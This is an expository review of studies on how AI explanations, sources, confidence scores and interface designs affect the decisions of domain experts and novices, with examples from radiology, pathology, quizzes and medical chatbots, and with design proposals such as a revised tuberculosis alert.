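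The novices' work was about 15% more complete. Half of them produced an analysis that ran from start to finish with example results, compared with two of the eight experts. The experts' work was somewhat more valid, scoring 59% against 50%. The experts also understood their work better, averaging 51% on questions about it, compared with 22% for novices. Four of the seven experts who could answer the question explained which facts their model used, but only one of ten novices did.

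Expertise didn't guarantee understanding. Three of the eight experts scored zero, including one who had handed the work to several agents and run out of time to review the result. Eleven of the 15 analyses with a trained model contained the circular error, and none of the people who submitted those 11, including four experts, had noticed it.

How people worked may matter as much as what they knew. Experts more often explored the data and divided the task into steps, while novices more often pasted in the whole assignment and looked over the result. Across both groups, people who stayed more involved finished less but understood more. Seven of the 12 novices and three of the eight experts were less involved than they had said they would be.

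The study had only 20 participants, so Ma and colleagues treat their findings as hypotheses for larger studies. The time limit probably made the experts look less productive, because the company's original hiring test gave candidates several days. The researchers also did not compare different explanations, so the study can't show which kind would have helped the novices understand their own work.

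### Answers that users can check

The computer scientists Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that an explanation helps when it lets the user check the AI's answer easily. If an AI refuses a loan and gives the applicant's income of $2,000 a month as the reason, a loan officer can compare that figure with a payslip. The officer can't do this if the screen shows only that income counted heavily against the applicant.

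The digit experiment fits this idea, as long as the effort of checking depends on what the user knows. Someone who reads ordinary digits can see at once that a 7 doesn't belong with three 1s. To check Kannada numerals the same way, they would need to know how much a numeral can vary before it becomes a different one. Ford and Keane cite research showing that experts process familiar images, such as fingerprints, faster and more accurately than novices, but lose this advantage when the images come from outside their field.

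Of the three kinds of help in the quiz, supporting passages were the most useful to novices, perhaps because comparing a passage with a question depends more on reading skill than on knowledge of trivia. The passages could also help experts answer sooner. On a question about Thoreau's essay *Civil Disobedience*, three experts who saw a passage about his refusal to pay a poll tax answered correctly before the question was half over. Without the passage, no one answered correctly until 72% of the way through.

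But the bird photographs show that an easy check can mislead. Even a novice can see whether three birds look different, though in this experiment that was unrelated to whether the AI was right. An explanation therefore needs to be easy to check in a way that helps people tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

Experts can also miss errors that are hard to check. Ma and colleagues also asked their participants to review a flawed analysis without AI. More than half caught most of the mistakes that were plain from the text, but almost nobody caught those that required comparing a claim with the numbers behind it. For example, no one noticed that the analysis discussed what a negative correlation would mean when the correlations were close to zero.

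The tutoring results are harder to explain this way. Participants had just learned the rules for effective praise, so they could have checked the AI's written reasons against them. But the reasons made them agree more with the AI's verdicts, whether right or wrong, so people may not check an explanation even when they can.

### Guidance that gets in the way

Educational psychologists have found that detailed guidance which helps beginners can hold back experienced learners, who have to work through material they already know. They call this the expertise reversal effect. If it applies to AI advice, explanations should help novices most and may slow experts down or distract them.

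In the quiz experiment, by contrast, experts got an extra benefit from seeing highlights and passages together, while novices did not. Feng and Boyd-Graber suggest that experts can process more information in a limited time and that the combination may have overloaded novices. Kalff and Simbeck's results for AI literacy are similar, since counterfactuals lowered comprehension among the managers who knew least about AI.

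The tutoring study offers little support for the effect either. Both groups took four or five seconds longer per message with written reasons, and the tutors' accuracy did not fall. This is a weak test, though, because the tutors were no better at the task than the other group to begin with.

Experts may avoid the burden by skipping what they don't need, as Naqvi's data scientists did with SHAP plots. Skipping is harder when the clutter is on the X-ray itself, which the Thai radiologists complained about. The expertise reversal effect also mainly concerns learning, which these experiments hardly measured, so it could still matter for trainees who use an AI for months. For single decisions, the evidence so far gives no good reason to assume that explanations help novices more than experts.

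### Explanations that clash with what experts believe

An expert who already has a view about a case can compare that view with the AI's reasons. If the two conflict, the expert may reject good advice or catch an error. A novice has less to compare the reasons with, and so is less likely to resist them.

The bird experts responded to conflicts of this kind, but they didn't always stick to their own views. When they had the right answer and the photographs given as an explanation consistently supported the AI's wrong one, they gave up their own answer 71% of the time.

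If the tutors disagreed with the AI, they seem to have disagreed with its verdict rather than its reasons. They overruled correct verdicts most often when they saw no explanation. If they had been objecting to the AI's reasons, they should have overruled it more often when those reasons were written out.

Experts may reject an AI's answer for reasons other than a clash with their prior beliefs. On one quiz question, three experts rejected the AI's correct answer, Copernicus. The passage on the screen supported the answer, but it said that the preface to his book "was not actually by him". Feng and Boyd-Graber think the word "not" confused the experts.

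Studies of trust suggest that experts respond to what they can evaluate. According to Ford and Keane, Bayer and colleagues found that explanations increased experts' trust in an AI system but not novices'. Nourani and colleagues found that experts trusted a system less if they saw its errors first. The order made no difference to novices, who overestimated the system's accuracy despite seeing several mistakes. Prior knowledge can therefore make experts more or less accepting of an AI, depending on what they see.

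To tell justified disagreement from stubbornness, researchers would need to record people's answers and reasons before showing them the AI's answers. Morrison and colleagues recorded only the answers beforehand, and Chen and colleagues recorded neither.

### Why the results conflict

Experts came out ahead with birds, and the supposed novices came out ahead in tutoring. The AI's accuracy explains part of this difference. In the tutoring study, people who saw the verdict alone made the right decision at these rates:

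| | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tutors | 79% | 34% |
| Non-tutors | 87% | 25% |

At the AI's actual accuracy of 80%, these rates give the tutors an overall accuracy of 70% and the non-tutors 74%. If the AI had been right only half the time, as it was with the birds, the tutors would have been slightly ahead, at 57% to 56%. The two groups would be equally accurate at an AI accuracy of about 57%. This assumes that people would respond to a worse AI in the same way, which is unlikely if they noticed its errors. Still, the same skepticism can help or hurt a group's accuracy, depending on how often the AI is right.

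The accuracy gap between the person and the AI also matters. On their own, the bird experts were nearly as accurate as the AI, so they could contribute a good deal. The bird novices were more than 40 percentage points behind it and could hardly do better than accept its answers. The tutors were about 10 points behind, and their separate knowledge was too weak to close the gap.

The researchers also meant different things by "expert". Morrison and colleagues tested the relevant skill, the most direct measure in this group. Ford and Keane relied on people's familiarity with a script, Feng and Boyd-Graber recruited from a community of enthusiasts, Chen and colleagues used professional training, and Ma and colleagues used self-ratings.

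Finally, most of the studies can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the AI's answer. Morrison's participants always saw an explanation with the answer, as did Ford and Keane's. Chen and colleagues included a condition with the answer alone, but their experts had no advantage in skill. Feng and Boyd-Graber varied the answer and the explanations separately, but only the experts faced opponents. A fairer test would divide people by measured skill, give them all the same working conditions, and choose at random who sees an explanation along with the AI's answer.

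## Designing explanations for domain experts

Experts add most to a human-AI team when the AI is wrong and they know enough to notice. An interface for experts should help them find these cases. Giving them the AI's answer and the patient's file is not enough, because experts with useful knowledge can still combine it badly with the AI's advice.

### Radiologists with and without the patient's history

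Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, measured what radiologists know that an AI doesn't and how well they combine that knowledge with the AI's predictions. They recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays drawn from 324 past patients. The radiologists always saw the X-ray, but the researchers varied whether they also saw the AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and lab results). History can change how a radiologist reads an image. For example, a cloudy patch in the lung often comes from pneumonia, but cancer becomes more likely if the patient has no cough.

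The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 image-recognition model trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It gives a probability for each condition based on the image alone. The researchers told participants this, described the AI's past performance, and showed them 50 example cases with its output.

Most of the radiologists (159) read 60 patients, 15 in each of the four conditions. Another 33 read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, waiting at least two weeks before rereading a patient so that they would forget the earlier reading. The other 35 read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it.

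Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues used the average judgment of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer. The specialists also saw each patient's history, which makes the standard harder to meet for an AI that sees only the X-ray. The main results cover two broad findings: cloudy patches in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

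The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A formula that best combined the AI's prediction with a radiologist's estimate would have been more accurate than 86% of them, so the radiologists' estimates added useful information. Seeing the patient's history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%. Seeing the AI's predictions did not significantly reduce their error, with or without the history.

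The AI's predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to its own. This helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but it made the radiologists less accurate when the AI was unsure. The predictions also helped radiologists who were unsure, but made those who had been confident that nothing was wrong less accurate. Overall, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

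### Two mistakes in combining evidence

To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula for how a radiologist's estimate changes after seeing the AI's prediction:

new log odds = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × (own log odds)

The odds are the probability that the condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent, and taking logarithms makes it possible to add separate pieces of evidence. Someone who combined the evidence perfectly would have *b* = *d* = 1, and would count only what the AI's prediction adds to what they already know. In the version that fitted best, the radiologists gave the AI far too little weight (*b* = 0.26) compared with their own judgment (*d* = 0.88).

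Giving the AI's predictions too little weight would make the AI less helpful, but it can't explain why the AI did harm. The harm came from a second mistake. The radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading of the same X-ray, which is a general form of correlation neglect.

Suppose 10% of patients have a certain condition. A radiologist sees a suspicious shadow and estimates a 60% probability of the condition, while the AI estimates 30% from the same shadow. If the AI usually gives about 70% when a radiologist sees a shadow like this one, its 30% is a reason for doubt, and she should lower her estimate. If she mistakenly treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence, she will raise hers instead, because 30% is three times the usual rate.

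In 22.5% of the readings, treating the AI as independent would lead a radiologist to adjust in the wrong direction. The AI's predictions made radiologists less accurate in these readings, as the theory predicts.

Agarwal and colleagues then worked out who should read each case, given the AI's prediction and the cost of a radiologist's time. They conclude that most cases should go to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist who can see the prediction.

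That conclusion depends on how radiologists behaved with this display, which gave probabilities without a heatmap or reasons. The participants also didn't use the tool long enough to learn how it behaves. The researchers leave open whether training would correct the mistakes, and whether the results apply to generative AI.

### Who benefits from the AI

A hospital might want to give the AI's predictions only to the radiologists who would benefit, perhaps the less experienced ones. In 2024, Yu and colleagues looked for traits that predict who benefits, using data on 140 of the same radiologists. About 48% of the radiologists improved on average with the AI, but Agarwal and colleagues report that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which ones would.

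In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), Martin found that radiologists gained more from the AI if they were well calibrated, meaning they were right about as often as they expected to be. This makes sense because deciding when to overrule an AI requires comparing its reliability with one's own. An interface could therefore show experts how often they were right in past cases when they felt 60% or 90% sure. The finding is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that this feedback would help.

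### What the model saw and where it fails

The simplest explanation to give an expert is which data the model used. A radiologist who reads "This model does not use the patient's history" learns where she may have information the model lacks. But Agarwal's participants had been told this and still combined the evidence badly, so a general notice during training is probably not enough.

The notice also leaves out which evidence the radiologist and the AI share, which she needs to know so that she doesn't count it twice. For a particular case, the screen could show that the AI's score comes from the patch she can already see, and list anything relevant in the record that the model didn't use. This is a reasonable response to the errors Agarwal and colleagues found, but they did not test it.

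Experts also want to know a model's general weaknesses before they start using it. For *Hello AI* (2019), Carrie Cai and colleagues interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them an AI's predictions about prostate cancer. Besides reasons for individual predictions, the pathologists wanted to know the AI's known strengths and limits, what its developers had designed it to do well, and its "point of view". They compared this to getting to know a colleague whose second opinion they might seek. A pathologist who knows that a colleague tends to grade tumors severely can take that into account.

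The comparison suggests what an introduction should contain. For example, pathologists could learn that the developers trained the model to miss as few cancers as possible, so it raises many false alarms, or that it is less accurate on a particular kind of inflamed tissue.

*Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021), a later case study, describes how a team wrote training materials of this kind for an AI that grades prostate cancer. Writing them changed the team's understanding of what users needed, and the materials affected the strategies pathologists used with the AI. A change in strategy does not show that diagnoses improved, so the case for such materials still rests mainly on what experts ask for and how they work.

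The Thai radiologists had learned through years of daily use that nipple shadows set off false alarms, and a new colleague could learn this from a one-page introduction. The page would need revising whenever the developers updated the model, because an expert watching for the old version's errors may miss new ones.

In *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, Simkute (2024) studied scientists and the developers who built software for them. She argues that experts need proper training and continued contact with developers before explanations can help them much.

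### Evidence in the terms of the field

Explanations in a field's own terms let experts use knowledge they already have. A radiologist can check the claim "calcified nodule with a smooth edge" by looking for the calcium and the edge. A heatmap alone, or a chart of the model's internal features, doesn't give her a claim she can check this way.

The order of the evidence matters as well as the vocabulary. *Improving Workflow Integration with xPath* (2020) presents a diagnosis tool for pathologists that follows the steps of their examination, so that they can check the AI's findings along the way. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), clinicians used some separate pieces of AI information to interpret measurements, and others to judge the patient's overall state or evaluate a treatment plan. Some resisted having AI information in this process at all. Still, these different uses are a good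 reason to offer evidence in small pieces that experts can use at different points, instead of one long justification at the end.

An explanation in fluent medical language is useful only if it is accurate, so developers need to test how often the AI correctly identifies the medical features it cites, just as they test its diagnoses.

### Evidence for and against each option

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) argues that designers should often drop the AI's recommendation. He compares two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what they think is the right answer, even when they aren't confident, and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it. When Miller described them during a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. He calls decision support that works like Prudence "evaluative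 AI".

Miller draws on research showing that experts tend to use intuition to narrow a problem down to a few likely options, and that good experts then look for evidence for and against each. An AI recommendation interrupts this process by drawing attention to a single option. In medical diagnosis, for example, the usual explanation helps the doctor judge the AI's reasoning, when the doctor's task is to work out what illness the patient has. Even a counterfactual explanation shows only why the AI rejected another diagnosis, without giving the reasons it might be right.

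Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version of this using a measure called weight of evidence:

weight of evidence = log [ P(feature if the hypothesis is true) / P(feature if it is false) ]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis, and a negative weight counts against it. Suppose calcium is visible in 60% of healed scars but in only 15% of similar patches with other causes. Calcium is then four times as likely in a scar as in another patch, so its weight is about +1.4. If a cavity appears in 5% of scars and 20% of other patches, its weight is about −1.4. The two weights cancel, so finding both features in a patch doesn't change how likely it is to be a scar.

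Adding the weights is correct only if the features are independent given the diagnosis, as Le's model assumed. If two features come from the same part of a shadow, adding their weights counts some evidence twice. Agarwal's radiologists made a similar mistake, and such a tool could include it in its totals. An expert can correct some problems by ignoring features that don't matter. In Le's example, a clinician examining a photograph of a skin lesion should ignore dense hair, however much weight the model gives it.

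Le and colleagues tested the approach with lay people, who judged from six facts whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence for all three prices. The third group made more accurate decisions than the first and agreed with wrong predictions less often, but it also disagreed with correct ones slightly more often. Participants in the third group also relied more on the evidence than on their own background knowledge. That may be fine for lay people, but a team that includes an expert needs the expert's background knowledge.

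*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no such benefit. Kornowicz asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four people earned more than the median income, based on 20 facts about them. The AI was a simple statistical model. The error score in the table is the average squared difference between the estimate and the truth. Someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25, and the AI alone scored 0.178.

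| What participants saw | Error score | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| The AI's estimate | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| The estimate and the evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence for and against, on request | 0.230 | 52 |

The last row is the closest to Miller's proposal. It had the worst score, but accuracy did not differ statistically significantly between the groups, so the experiment doesn't show that the approach does harm. People in that group did take significantly longer than those without AI. Only 57 of the 91 looked at the evidence in every round. When participants described how they had decided, those without AI mentioned an average of 3.1 facts about the person, compared with 1.6 among those who could request evidence, so the evidence may have replaced some of their own thinking.

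Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested a related idea with 35 experts, who were surgeons, other physicians and advanced practice providers. They had limited time to decide whether injured children in 12 simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They handled some cases without AI. In others, a simulated AI organized the patient's information, and in some of those it also made a recommendation, which was occasionally wrong.

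Participants made significantly better decisions with both the information and the recommendation than with no AI. Decisions with the information alone did not differ significantly from those in either of these conditions, so the study doesn't show that adding the recommendation improved decisions. Participants saw the recommendation at the end of each case, when many had already formed a view. Some used it to check their decision, while others thought it lacked nuance or could bias them.

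None of these experiments fully tests Miller's proposal. He intends it for infrequent, high-stakes decisions where an accountable person has time to explore the options. Le and Kornowicz tested lay people, and Mastrianni's experts were under time pressure. The proposal also seems a poor fit for a radiologist who reads 31 chest films a day, at least for the routine ones. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) points out that weighing evidence for several options takes more effort, and people may prefer the ease of a recommendation.

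For now, the evidence doesn't justify hiding a good recommendation from experts. A sensible compromise is to let them record their own view first, then show them the evidence for and against both that view and the AI's. But Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists who judged first made less use of the AI's advice, even when the AI was more accurate.

### Physicians who use language models

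A language model can discuss a case in medical terms, argue for several diagnoses and answer follow-up questions, so it might meet most of these needs at once. In a randomized trial published in 2024, Goh and colleagues gave 50 American physicians written cases to diagnose. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference works, and half had only the reference works. Graders scored the reasoning as well as the final diagnosis.

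The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it. Kornowicz cites this trial as a sign that help from a much better AI doesn't necessarily improve people's performance.

Part of the gap may come from how people used the model. The researchers wrote careful instructions for GPT-4 when they tested it alone, while the physicians had no special training in how to question it. The physicians also had no information that GPT-4 lacked, because someone had already examined the patient and chosen the relevant facts for the written case. A doctor at the bedside may notice something that never reaches the record, and this trial could not measure the value of such observations.

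Goh and colleagues found a clearer benefit in a 2025 trial in which 92 physicians decided how to manage patients' care in written cases. These decisions often involve trade-offs without a single right answer. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, but took longer. They did about as well as GPT-4 alone, so the trial doesn't show that the physicians improved on the model. Language models in 2026 are much stronger than GPT-4, so physicians may have less to add in cases like these.

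A designer can't rely on a conversation to bring out what the expert knows. If a physician types in only facts already in the file, the model and the physician will share the same evidence. The interface could ask for what is missing, with a prompt such as "What did you notice in the examination that isn't in the notes?"

### One alert, before and after

The tuberculosis alert shows how to combine these choices. The AI marks a patch at the top of the right lung and reports "tuberculosis, 78%", but the patient had tuberculosis ten years ago. Suppose the hospital has checked its last 200 tuberculosis alerts and found 44 false alarms, 26 of them caused by healed scars.

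| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Appears when the film opens | Appears after the radiologist records a first reading |
| Main message | "Tuberculosis, 78%" | "Patch in right upper lobe: active tuberculosis (78%) or healed scar?" |
| Evidence | A heatmap | "For active disease: possible cavity. For a scar: calcium, lung tissue pulled upward." The radiologist can switch the marks on and off. |
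| Data used | Not stated | "This film only. The score reflects the patch you can see. Not used: earlier films, symptoms, history." |
| Weak spot | Not stated | "26 of the last 44 false alarms were healed scars." |
| Next step | None | A link to the old diagnosis and the film from ten years ago |

The link to the old film is probably the most valuable change. If the patch looks the same as it did ten years ago, it is probably a scar. If it has grown, the radiologist has good reason to suspect active disease. In both cases she gets information the AI didn't have, whereas the original alert only prompted her to agree or disagree about a patch that she and the AI had both analyzed.

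She can use the note about scars to decide when to be skeptical, which makes it more useful than a general warning that the AI can be wrong. The 78% stays on the screen because the experiments give no good reason to remove it.

The new alert takes longer to read, so the hospital could show the full version only when the radiologist and the AI disagree, and a single line when they agree. That would save time on most films but remove the prompt to look again when both have made the same mistake. A radiologist who had called the patch tuberculosis, as the AI did, would not see the reminder about scars. The link to the old film should therefore appear whenever the record contains a relevant diagnosis, whether or not she agrees with the AI.

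### Whether experts keep their skill

All of this assumes that the expert can still recognize the AI's errors after using it for years. Suppose an AI makes 20 errors in 200 cases, and a radiologist could at first have caught 10 of them unaided. If her skill fades and she can catch only 4, the team loses 6 of the 10 corrections she could have made. The hospital might not notice, because the AI is still right in 180 cases and she disagrees with it less often.

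*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) observed such a change in practice, following nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported at first, but only 12% by the second year. Patient mortality did not change.

The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, which would be an improvement, or they may have begun checking it less carefully. The figures fit both explanations, and they don't show how well the radiologists would have read the scans without the AI.

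Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how experienced doctors at four centers in Poland performed colonoscopies without AI, before and after the centers introduced an AI to highlight polyps during the examination. In examinations done without the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% in the three months after.

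The comparison is seriously weakened because the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to AI exposure, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have caused the drop. Critics noted that the total number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Even with the AI on, they found adenomas in only about 25% of patients, a lower rate than before it was introduced. Since the AI was supposed to help them find more, this suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed too.

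Three months is also a short time for someone who has done thousands of colonoscopies to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have become less attentive when they expected the AI's help, which could be easier to reverse. The study is a good reason to monitor how doctors perform without AI, but it doesn't establish that AI causes lasting loss of skill.

Trainees could be at greater risk, since they may never develop the skill. Simkute describes a growing gap between new experts, who know a lot about AI but less about their field, and older ones with the opposite strengths. She recommends explanations that teach as well as advise.

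What the interface shows may affect how much people learn. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an experiment on nutrition decisions in which lay people learned more when they saw an AI's explanation without its recommendation than when they had no AI. Those who received a recommendation after making their own decision showed no measurable learning. So a design that helps an expert with the current case might not be the best one for keeping their knowledge up to date.

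A hospital could set aside some cases for radiologists to read without the AI and give them the correct answers afterward. Past cases with known outcomes would be safest, because no current patient would go without the AI's help. The sample should include many cases that the AI got wrong, since a radiologist can score well overall while losing the ability to catch the AI's errors.

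## Designing explanations for novices

Novices often can't tell a sound explanation from one that is merely plausible, so a fuller explanation may only make a wrong answer more convincing. For example, an explanation that mentions a cavity in the lung is just as clear to a tuberculosis patient when there is no cavity.

Asking novices which explanation they prefer doesn't solve this problem. In *What is the focus of XAI in UI design?*, Lei, He and Zeng (2024) had 19 people rate four ways of explaining a fictional heart diagnosis. One of the five criteria was whether users found the explanation convincing, so a design could score well on it by persuading people of a wrong diagnosis.

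### Explanations and sources in a chatbot's answer

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, used questions that most lay people can't answer unaided. In August 2024, 308 American adults each answered eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, they saw an answer from an AI called Theta, which was right half the time. The answer came with a paragraph of supporting details, three links to sources, both or neither. The researchers had prepared the answers with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine. Participants could open the links but not search the web.

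The table shows how often participants' final answers were correct.

| What came with the AI's answer | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 22% |
| Explanation | 78% | 17% |
| Sources | 73% | 32% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 23% |

Explanations made people follow the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, while sources made them follow right answers more and wrong answers less. Explanations also made people less likely to ask follow-up questions that might have exposed a mistake. When the AI gave a wrong answer with no support, 65% of participants wrote a follow-up question, compared with 28% when it explained the wrong answer.

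Most people (189 of the 308) never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, participants who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who saw links but didn't open any. More careful people may have been more likely to click, so the links may account for only part of that gap. The links in this experiment were also real and mostly accurate. Kim and colleagues warn that chatbots sometimes cite pages that don't support their claims, and that bad links could make an answer look more trustworthy. A designer could show the relevant sentence from the source beside each claim, so users can check it without opening a link.

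Some of Theta's wrong answers came with explanations that contradicted them. One answer was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly 30% of the time if the explanation contained a contradiction and 17% if it was consistent. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, so differences between the questions could account for some of this gap. Even with a contradiction, participants accepted the wrong answer about 70% of the time. Kim and colleagues suggest highlighting contradictions automatically. This would suit novices, who can see that 213 is about half of 430 without knowing anything about South America.

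The best design also depends on how accurate the AI is. Sources alone protected people best against wrong answers, but people followed right answers more often when they also had an explanation. If the same rates held for an AI that was right 90% of the time, people would be right about 74% of the time with sources and an explanation, and 69% with sources alone. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly, so these rates may not apply to easier questions.

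### Fewer and plainer reasons

Removing explanations altogether would make novices reject more good advice, as Kim's participants did when they saw an answer with no explanation. A better approach is to keep the few reasons the user can check, such as an income figure a loan applicant can compare with her payslip. She can't do much with "Your ratio of debt to income is unfavorable" unless the screen also shows her debt, her income and the lender's limit for the ratio.

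Adding more reasons to an explanation may crowd out the useful ones, as may have happened to novices in the quiz experiment. Plain language also carries a risk. Kim and colleagues point out that the qualities that make an explanation easy for lay people to follow may also make them rely on it too much. Designers should therefore test simplified explanations alongside wrong answers as well as right ones.

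### Interfaces that force reflection

A reason that users can check helps only if they check it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested cognitive forcing functions, which are interface designs that push people to think before they accept advice. The term comes from medicine, where examples include checklists and a pause before a diagnosis.

The 199 crowd workers in the analysis saw photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate ingredient of similar flavor. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. It listed the ingredients it had recognized and suggested replacements, with the carbohydrate reduction and flavor similarity of each. When it was wrong, it had missed the main source of carbohydrates, so a user could in principle catch the error by comparing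 the list with the photograph.

Two ordinary interfaces showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of them added a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. The other three forced some reflection:

- *On demand:* the user had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion.
- *Wait:* the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.
- *Own answer first:* the user made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and could then change their mind.

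The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Ordinary interfaces | Forced reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forced reflection more than tripled people's accuracy on meals where the AI was wrong, but they still did much worse on those meals than people who had no AI. Their overall accuracy hardly changed. The averages imply that their accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% on meals where the AI was right. They had become somewhat better at telling good advice from bad, since they gained 19 points where the AI was wrong and lost only about 5 where it was right. But the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the loss nearly cancelled the gain.

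The three kinds of forced reflection did not differ significantly, so the experiment is not evidence that asking for an answer first works better than a 30-second wait. Asking first does have a practical advantage, because it records what the user would have decided alone.

People rated the forcing interfaces as somewhat more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). Average trust and willingness to use the system were also slightly lower, though not significantly. Across the interfaces, people who trusted and liked the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A designer who picks the interface with the best ratings could therefore pick the one that leaves users most exposed to the AI's errors.

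Buçinca and colleagues also examined who benefited by dividing participants by need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys thinking hard. The complete task required both the right ingredient and the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, forced reflection raised high scorers' success rate on this task from 2% to 11%. Low scorers' rate went from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant change. The researchers conclude that the method mostly helps people who already have an advantage.

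That conclusion is less clear for the simpler step of picking the ingredient to replace, where the high scorers improved from 8% to 29% and the low scorers from 9% to 26%, both significant gains. The high scorers trusted and liked the forcing interfaces less, but the low scorers didn't rate them any worse. The people least inclined to reflect without prompts might therefore accept stricter ones.

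### Uncertainty that leads to an action

Confidence scores are useful only if they are well calibrated. A screen for novices could present a score of 78% as "Of 100 X-rays with a score like this, about 78 showed tuberculosis." The developer has to check that this holds for patients like those who will read it.

Even a calibrated confidence score may not help someone who has no knowledge of the subject. A patient who sees "55%" beside a diagnosis has good reason to doubt it but doesn't know enough to suggest a better one. In the meal experiment, the interface with a confidence figure did no better than the one without it. Papantonis and Belle's crowd workers did benefit from confidence scores, but they knew something about jobs and earnings.

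A low score should therefore come with an action the novice can take. For instance, a skin-photo app could ask for a sharper picture or book an appointment with a nurse. Without such an option, the novice can only worry or guess.

### Drawing out what the novice knows

Patients know when their pain started and what it feels like, but an AI can't use these facts unless someone enters them. A randomized study by Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, shows how easily people leave these facts out.

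Newsmax's *Study* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a study in which researchers and a group of doctors wrote 10 medical scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. They asked 1,298 people in Britain to work out what was wrong and what to do next, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a doctor. Some participants used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R). The control group used whatever they normally would, such as a web search or their own experience.

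When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, they identified the condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The control group did at least as well. One of the researchers, a family doctor, writes in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that people who used chatbots were less likely than the control group to identify the condition.

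Users left some information out of their prompts. About half of the mistakes seemed to come from what users typed, according to CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, a reprinted *New York Times* article. One participant reported severe stomach pains lasting an hour, but left out where the pain was and how often it came. The model suggested indigestion, though the full details would probably have led it to suggest gallstones.

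Small differences in wording also mattered. Two participants described the same scenario, bleeding on the brain, and both mentioned a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The one who wrote "worst headache ever" was correctly sent to the hospital, but a model told the one who described a "terrible" headache to lie down in a dark room.

The right condition often appeared in the models' replies, but users didn't always notice it or remember it when they gave their final answer.

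This information asymmetry is awkward because the person who has the facts doesn't know which ones matter. Becker's Hospital Review's *Study* likewise reports that participants often didn't know what to tell the models. Doctors handle this by asking questions, and Bean argues that chatbots should do the same instead of leaving users to work out what is relevant.

An interface could begin with the questions a nurse would ask, such as "Is this the worst headache you have ever had?" The patient can answer yes or no, so the advice no longer depends on whether they write "worst" or "terrible". The system could then list the facts it has recorded and let the patient correct them. It should put the recommended action at the top of its reply, with the likely condition and the reasons below, so that the patient doesn't have to search a long conversation for them. Bean and colleagues did not test these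 changes, but each addresses a failure they observed.

Better questions could improve users' decisions only to a limited extent with these models. Even with the complete scenario, the models chose the right action in 56.3% of cases, about 12 points more than their users. The gap of about 60 points in identifying conditions therefore overstates how much safer people's decisions could become. Futurism's *Millions of Americans Are Talking to AI* describes a separate test of 21 language models, which failed on more than 80% of cases with ambiguous symptoms but 40% of those that included examination findings and lab results. The second group was also more straightforward, so the extra information may explain only part of the difference.

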